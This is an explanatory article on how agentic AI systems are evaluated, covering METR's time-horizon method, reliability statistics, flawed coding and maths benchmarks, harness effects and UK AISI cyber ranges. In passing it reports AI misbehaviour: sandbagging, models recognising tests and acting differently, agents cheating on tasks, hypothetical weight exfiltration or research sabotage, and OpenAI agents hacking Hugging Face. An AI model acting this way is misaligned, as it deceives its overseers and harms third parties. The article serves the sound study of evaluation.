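# Evaluating powerful and agentic AI systems in practice: methods, institutions and public accountability

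## What is an AI evaluation, and what can its result show?

An AI evaluation is a planned procedure that produces evidence about what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. AI companies use the results when deciding whether to release a product, postpone it or add protections first. Governments, universities and specialised nonprofits also run evaluations. A chatbot test can consist of a question and an answer. Many newer products are agents, which work through long tasks on their own using a browser, a command line or a company's internal tools, and these are much harder to test.

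The result of an evaluation is an observation of what a particular system, set up in a particular way, did on particular tasks. Claims such as "the agent is safe" or "the agent is reliable" are about other occasions, most of them in the future, that evaluators did not observe. Inferring such claims from the result requires premises that the test did not supply, and many disputes about AI evaluation are about those premises.

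### Models, systems and agents

A model is the trained network, essentially a large file of numbers (its weights) that turns an input into an output. Customers usually use a model through a system, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. An agent is a system that takes many steps towards a goal on its own. The Singapore definition adds that it makes plans, handles uncertain outcomes and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the term has no widely accepted definition, and builds on a proposal to treat agency as a matter of degree, with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy,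 goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

A model becomes an agent mostly through ordinary software, which evaluators call the harness when they use it in a test. The harness sends the model a description of the goal and a list of available actions, such as opening a web page or running a command. The model replies with an action. The harness carries it out, adds the outcome to the record and prompts the model for the next action. This loop runs until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit on time or on tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Rewriting the instructions, adding a tool or doubling the limit can change the score even if the model stays the same. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give, and two teams that put different amounts of it into the same model can reach different conclusions about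 its abilities.

Published results often cover the underlying model rather than the agent that the public uses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 products and found few evaluations of the agentic setup. Only four of the products (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests and safeguards. The index found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. Relying on tests of the model can lead to what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining only a part, such as one component in isolation.

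### What the test is after

Capability is what a system can do, propensity is what it tends to do unprompted, and a safeguard is a measure against harm, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a monitor that watches an agent's actions. A model might be able to write working attack code, never do so unless a user asks, and refuse most users who do ask. Evidence about one of these three properties is poor evidence about the others. A refusal, for instance, doesn't show whether the model could have done what was asked. For this reason, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has given outside testers in cybersecurity and biology versions of its models both with and without safeguards, as *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes.

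An evaluation can also show more easily that a system can do something than that it cannot. One genuine success is enough to establish a capability, but after a hundred failures the system might still succeed with a better harness, more time or further training, or it might have been deliberately underperforming, which evaluators call sandbagging. Likewise, in tests of propensity, a single case of bad behaviour shows that it happens, but no number of clean runs shows that it never will. If an agent misbehaves in none of 100 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be almost 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a million runs in real use would produce nearly 30,000 incidents.

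Evaluators can gather such evidence in several ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so different systems can take the same test. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and keep changing their approach until a safeguard fails or they run out of time. OpenAI distinguishes red teaming from what it calls expert probing, in which specialists bring their own realistic tasks. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts tried biological scenarios on a version of each model that answers any request, and scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

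An audit covers the company as well as the product. As Brundage and colleagues define it, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Part of the work is verification, which means checking whether a particular statement is true, such as a company's report of how much computing power it used for a training run. An auditor therefore needs non-public information, whereas someone running a benchmark may need only a paid account.

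### Who runs it, and on what terms

First-party evaluation is a developer's testing of its own system. The developer has the best access and knows the system best, but it also has a product to sell. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that is neither the developer nor a customer. The label doesn't cover the terms on which the evaluator works, which often come from a contract with the developer. OpenAI, for example, has its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay them whatever the result, though some decline payment. OpenAI calls the outcome a "third party assessment". That is accurate about the organisations involved, but "contracted evaluation" is clearer, because a reader could easily take "third party" to mean that the developer had no say.

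An evaluator can also test a public product without the developer's cooperation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, shows in its list of model evaluation reports whether the developer was involved. Of the 15 entries from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 are labelled "partnership" and three "no company involvement". Those three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which published the weights for anyone to download. METR accepts free access and tokens from companies but no payment for any of this work, so a "partnership" with METR is not a paid contract.

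### Ninety out of a hundred

Suppose a company has built an agent that books travel. Its testers write 100 tasks and run the agent once on each, and a checking program marks 90 of the runs as passes. The company wants to tell customers, based on this observation, that the agent is reliable.

If the 100 tasks were a random draw from everything customers will ever request, chance alone would leave a plausible range of about 83 to 94 per cent for the true success rate (a 95 per cent confidence interval, by Wilson's method). Calling the system "reliable" also requires a standard for how often it must succeed. At 90 per cent per booking, a customer who makes ten bookings has only about a 35 per cent chance that all ten come out right, if failures are independent.

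And that is the friendly case, because nobody can draw test tasks at random from the future. Before the company may say that its agent is reliable for customers, at least the following must hold as well:

- The tasks resemble what customers want. Say 80 of the test tasks were simple return flights, of which the agent passed 78, and 20 were trips with several stops, of which it passed 12. That makes 90. If half of all real requests involve several stops, the same agent will succeed about 79 per cent of the time.
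- The agent has the same tools and limits in use as in the test. A practice copy of a booking site may have no sold-out fares and no bank that declines the card.
- The scoring is correct. A checker that looks only for a confirmation page will pass an agent that booked the right flight in the wrong month. A checker that is too strict will fail a perfectly sensible alternative.
- Customers get the version that the testers had. Developers change models and the software around them all the time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to carry explicit conditions and to lapse when those no longer hold.
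- The agent did not recognise the test, or recognition made no difference. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. An agent that double-checks dates only when it suspects a test would earn its 90 and then do worse with customers.

The severity of the ten failures also matters. If the agent stopped and asked for help each time, customers would lose a few minutes. If it bought ten non-refundable tickets to the wrong city, nobody should sell the product, even though its score would be the same. The score also doesn't show what the agent would do if it had access to a saved credit card and received an upgrade offer that the customer never saw. Testing this propensity requires giving the agent the opportunity to act on such an offer.

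Researchers use "validity" to mean how well a result supports the claim someone draws from it. In practice, validity is often low. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, takes its title from the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that sources of variance multiply as the scope widens from a model to a system to several agents at once. "It's a mess," she said. Still, the company with the travel agent learned something from its test. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce also told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence on safety.

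An evaluator can also start with the claim. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, proposes that the developer state a safety claim and the evaluators try to verify or falsify it. For the travel agent, the claim might be that it never spends more than the customer authorised, and the testers would look for a counterexample. Other evaluators examine whether a test supports the claim drawn from it. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture the behaviours they target, including deception and manipulation.

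### When an evaluation can take place

Evaluation can begin during training, when developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks), while researchers from another firm, Goodfire, analyse models during training runs.

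The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's staff use the model on the company's own projects, often long before any release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month, whether or not the companies ever released the models to the public.

The most familiar kind of testing happens just before release, and it is usually hurried. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. After release, anyone with an account can run tests, and real use begins to produce evidence too. Evaluation can also follow an incident. METR's *Featured Research* list includes an investigation, dated 26 August 2026, of how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

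Until recently, most outside testing took place shortly before release. METR argued in January 2025 that a powerful AI model, unlike a car or a toy, can endanger the public before customers get it, because the developer can create risk merely by possessing or using it. Thieves can steal the weights, an employee can secretly misuse the model, or an agent working inside the company can pursue a goal nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines. A test just before release comes too late for any such harm that has already happened, and a model that is never released may never get that test. METR still called pre-release testing likely necessary, but insufficient on its own. The Hugging Face attack is a later example. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it arose much earlier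 in development, so tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in arguing for embedded evaluators because it was preparing to work inside developers itself, but the point about timing holds regardless.

### A short history

Outside testing of this kind is only a few years old. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, early access to several versions of GPT-4 to assess whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. The center's team, ARC Evals, which later became the independent nonprofit METR, could not fine-tune the model (train it further). METR dates the resulting report, which also covered Anthropic's Claude, to 17 March 2023. ARC Evals then published its methods in what it described as a pilot study before becoming independent. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic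 cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* describes. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer as a whole instead of one model at a time, and the exercise with four companies followed early in 2026. The Hugging Face attack came in July, and in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives the team's size as six. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported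 that many safety researchers considered the terms far narrower than the September pledge.

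## How is the capability of an agent measured?

To test an agent, people have to build an environment for it to work in and then check what it did there. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that evaluating one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs themselves should in theory finish in about a day. METR's procedure is a good example to follow from start to finish because METR describes it in detail and it produces the best-known measurement of agents, the time horizon.

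### From task to score

Evaluators begin by choosing tasks. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each must be self-contained, with a criterion for success that a program can check. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the easiest, picking the shell script from a list of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The choice of tasks limits every later claim, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

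The next step is to build the environment, usually an isolated computer with the files and tools the task requires, plus a program that scores the outcome. Mistakes are common at this step. When METR (2026) revised its collection in January, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily get the score without doing the work.

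The next step is elicitation, in which METR tries the new model on a small development set of tasks, picks a suitable harness and fixes spurious failures. If a model fails only because the harness cannot parse the format of its commands, the failure is not evidence about its ability. The development tasks have to be separate from the test tasks so that the evaluators don't tune the harness to the test.

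METR now runs each agent six times independently on each test task, with a limit on time and tokens for each run. It then checks whether the token limit was high enough, since an agent that runs out of tokens fails regardless of its ability. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task produces a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. For METR's eight-hour machine-learning problems, for example, Kwa and colleagues used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

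A pass isn't final until someone has looked at how the agent got it. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious transcripts, staff flag more by hand, and several human reviewers settle the score. Transcripts also help to explain honest failures. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1. The older model had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 in only two. But o1 had given up too early in 16, against eight for GPT-4. (The comparison isn't quite fair, because o1 failed on harder tasks.)

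The last stage is to report the uncertainty. Six runs on one task are not six independent pieces of evidence, because any oddity in the task affects them all. METR therefore draws a random sample of task families, then of tasks within those families, then of runs on those tasks, and recalculates the result. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range that covers 95 per cent of the results. This range reflects chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not errors that affect all the tasks alike, such as human testers who were too slow throughout.

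### Once in five, or five out of five

Repeated runs allow two quite different summaries. One is the chance that the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, which researchers often write as pass@k. The other is the chance that it succeeds every time (pass^k). For an agent with probability p of success on each attempt, and independent attempts, the formulas are:

at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

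success every time = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of attempts has a 99.97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and a 33 per cent chance of succeeding in all five. A company could truthfully advertise either number.

Which measure matters depends on the consequences of a failure. A programmer who can test each attempt and discard the bad ones needs the agent to succeed only once in several attempts. The same measure matters to anyone worried about misuse, as long as an attacker can retry easily and a failed attempt doesn't expose the attack. Someone who leaves an agent to pay invoices unattended needs it to succeed every time. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and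 Sol in ChatGPT Work*. If every question were equally hard, that would imply a success rate of about 91 per cent per attempt.

But tasks are not equally hard, and the formulas can be badly wrong when applied to an average success rate. METR gives an example from GPT-5, whose 50 per cent horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the inconsistent third, its average would be 50 per cent, and the formulas would predict at least one success in five attempts on 97 per cent of tasks and five successes on 3 per cent. The real figures would be 66 and 34 per cent. Retrying would therefore help much less than the average suggests, and the agent would be much more reliable on the tasks it can do. A developer should publish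 the results for each task, or at least calculate both statistics for each task before averaging.

### The time horizon

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it has an even chance of success. It does not measure how long the agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

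To get the human times, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in only 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks longer than 30 seconds. For 21 tasks the researchers had no usable human time, so they estimated one.

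These times are open to dispute. They include only successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people who gave up would have needed longer. But the testers were also new to each task, so they probably took longer than someone familiar with the work would have. On a few jobs from METR's own code base, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times better. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

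Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the human sample is tiny and biased, and that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His criticism of the sample has some merit, because the longer tasks with measured times had, on average, only three or four successful attempts each. Still, if the testers were uniformly too slow by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the rate of growth would not change. Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single model's horizon for a similar reason. Errors in the human times would distort the trend only if they grew with the length of the task, which is quite possible, because METR has the fewest measurements for the longest tasks.

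With a human time for each task and a success rate for each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100 per cent on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is one half. Fitting the curve means finding the h and b that best match the observed successes and failures. METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

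The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds equal exp(b(log2 h − log2 t)), so each doubling of task length divides them by exp(b). Solving for t gives the task length at any success rate p:

log2 t = log2 h − ln(p / (1 − p)) / b

### Sixteen hours, or four minutes

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder, gives the model's 50 per cent horizon as "at least 16 hours". For illustration, we can assume that the 50 per cent horizon is exactly 16 hours and the 80 per cent horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes.

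Sixteen hours is 5.2 times as long as 3 hours 6 minutes, or 2.37 doublings. At 80 per cent the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. So b is 1.386 divided by 2.37, or about 0.59 per doubling, and each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. For 99 per cent reliability the odds must be 99 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 99 is 4.595. This corresponds to a task 7.85 doublings shorter than 16 hours, or about four minutes long.

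The 99 per cent horizon of four minutes is an illustrative calculation from a lower bound, and nobody has measured it. The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Metavert gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the 50 per cent horizon. If the 80 per cent horizon stays fixed and the 50 per cent horizon rises from the bottom of that interval to the top, the 99 per cent horizon falls from 18 minutes to 14 seconds. The curve is also least trustworthy for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between tasks of under a minute and longer ones, which a smooth curve can't reproduce.

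The example does show why an agent with a long horizon can still keep failing at small things. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons across the models they tested. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few broken tasks would ruin the result. If the scorer is faulty on one task in 50, a perfect agent scores 98 per cent and so has no 99 per cent horizon.

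### Why the measure ran out

Evaluators need tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which an agent succeeds half the time in order to locate that length. METR's January revision, Time Horizon 1.1, raised the total from 170 to 228 tasks and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A few weeks later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called the enlarged collection nearly saturated. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. There is therefore hardly any data on how a model with a 16-hour time horizon performs on longer tasks. Since May, METR's chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

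The confidence intervals widened as models approached the ceiling. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | METR, January 2026 |
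| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Metavert |

(The January values predate a correction in March, when METR fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting.)

The estimates depend on which tasks are in the collection, even well below the ceiling. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent. Together, such changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions don't measure exactly the same thing.

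Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of human labour. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. If it wanted three successful human attempts at a 40-hour task, and half of all attempts failed, as in the original study, it would need six people for a week each, or 240 hours. Ten such tasks would take about as much human labour as all the attempts in the original paper, and the models might well have improved by the time the work was finished.

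Long tasks also give an agent more opportunities to cheat, and how evaluators score cheating can affect the result more than any other factor. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on this choice.

METR has tried to avoid the cost by finding long tasks that are cheap to check. In MirrorCode, which it developed with the research group Epoch, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June estimates that the longest tasks agents could complete there would take a person weeks. The result is impressive, but these tasks are unusual because a finished version of the program already exists.

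Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a newer estimate on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added more open-ended tasks and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than those in the original collection. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. Both figures deserve some caution because the press reported them second-hand and without confidence intervals, and the one-week figure again depends on estimates of human time.

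The open-ended tasks may be the more useful addition because current models still fail at them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the results useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No program can score work like this, so METR has to use expert judgment, which is slower and will be harder for other groups to reproduce.

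### Simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to attack without human help. METR tests agents on a couple of hundred unrelated tasks, whereas a range is one long task in which each stage depends on the earlier ones.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Counting the steps an agent completes is more informative than recording a pass or fail, because even a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long chain. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of success at every step would complete all 32 only 19 per cent of the time, while one with a 98 per cent chance would do so 52 per cent of the time. A modest improvement can therefore look like a sudden leap if evaluators record only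 complete attacks. However, the steps differ in difficulty, so completing 16 of them is not necessarily half the work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that in April 2026 AISI reported the first complete attack, by Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a route through it. An agent passes if it gains administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

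On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, with a twelfth lost to an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At these prices an attacker could afford many attempts, so even a model with a much lower success rate would be a concern.

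GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be as low as 78 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A larger source of uncertainty is that all 12 runs were on the same network. They are good evidence that the model can reliably break into Zero Energy, but they do not show how often it would succeed on company networks in general.

The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched for intruders, and neither people nor AI responded to the attack. In a real company, a 15-hour intrusion would give defenders most of a day to notice the agent and cut it off. A range without live defenders can't show whether they would succeed, or whether the agent could reach its goal undetected. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation and are no evidence that a model could evade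 a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Several other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking and switched off one Windows protection because it worked poorly in the simulation. A setup error also started the agents further inside the network than AISI intended, though still without login credentials. But Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI expects that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve on these results, so it treats them as a minimum for what the models can do. For the next version, AISI plans stronger isolation within the network and separate tests starting outside and inside it, which should show how much the agents' starting position mattered.

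## Why do test scores often fail to predict behaviour in use?

AISI's hardest cyber range has no security team, which reduces its ecological validity, the degree to which test conditions resemble those of use. A test has poor construct validity if it measures something other than the ability it is meant to measure. Its scoring is unreliable if another grader, or another run of the same agent, would produce a different result. A test can be sound in one of these respects and weak in another. For example, two examiners may agree on every mark in a spelling test, but it is still a poor test of whether someone can write a novel.

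### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability since 2024, shows how construct validity can fail. Each of its 500 problems comes from an issue reported in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass hidden tests. OpenAI created the collection by having three experts review each of 1,699 older problems and keeping those that seemed fair.

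In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of its problems, each reviewed by at least six software engineers. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). The most common fault, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that required details the problem description never mentioned. One hidden test imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution fails if it gives that function another name. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests require fixes for three.

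The 59.4 per cent covers only problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests are most likely to turn up among those, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty problems, which means at least 16 per cent of the full 500 are faulty. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and faulty problems might have caused most of the remaining failures.

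Yet models solve some of the "impossible" problems because they have seen the answers during training, which researchers call contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them it recalled, in its written reasoning, roughly which version of the software had introduced a parameter that the tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect this exposure, although its audit doesn't show how many points the exposure adds.

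OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later retracted the recommendation. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A researcher, working from reviews by AI agents, judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken (27.4 per cent of all public tasks). In a separate review, with five human engineers assigned to each flagged task, the engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1 per cent). Both reviews would have missed any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

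Broken tasks can also inflate a score. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 per cent, or about 587 tasks. If only 482 tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least 105 that the engineers considered broken. Some of these have tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). For the version released in June, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Because the review covered the whole collection and not just the problems that models failed, this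 figure is a better measure of FrontierMath's overall quality than the 59.4 per cent is of SWE-bench Verified's.

FrontierMath uses only problems whose answer is a number or another concrete expression, because these are easy to grade. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post about an earlier generation of models, argues that such problems usually require rather different skills from other mathematics. Even correct answers may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model can write a proof.

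### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline, so it isn't simply the share of games completed. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. Both were for the same model on the same games, with different harnesses.

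With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

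| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores are the best from each harness, and they come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points to more than 80. With no reasoning, Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard one. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

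Astra's 62.7 per cent can be compared with the scores of other models that ran in the Standard harness, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent. Its 99.9 per cent is evidence of what it can do in these games with the memory features that OpenAI built for it. Many news reports compared the 99.9 with Sol's 7.8, but that gap reflects both a better model and a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet made this mistake too. Neither score shows that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, and ARC Prize doesn't claim otherwise. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most situations in the world lack.

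OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings of its products, ChatGPT and Codex. It had an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is right for someone deciding whether to use Codex. ARC Prize, however, wants to compare all models through the same interface, and it thinks a future general intelligence should manage without special help.

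### Should evaluators test the model or the system?

The ARC-AGI-3 result supports evaluating the whole system that people will use. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) provide much more systematic evidence in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. They gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as using images to estimate the distances of galaxies, and supplied specialist models that the agents could run. They varied the information the agent received, how it reasoned, how firmly they instructed it to check its work, the time limit, and the size of the underlying model. They ran each of the resulting 432 configurations five times on every task.

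Information had the largest effect on scores. Going from no extra information to a full recipe shifted the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between repeated runs, depending on the task, while going from the smallest model to the largest shifted it by 0.2 to 1.3 times that spread. This ranking partly reflects how far the researchers moved each setting, since a full recipe is a lot of help. The ranking also varied by model, and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 the time limit mattered more than information.

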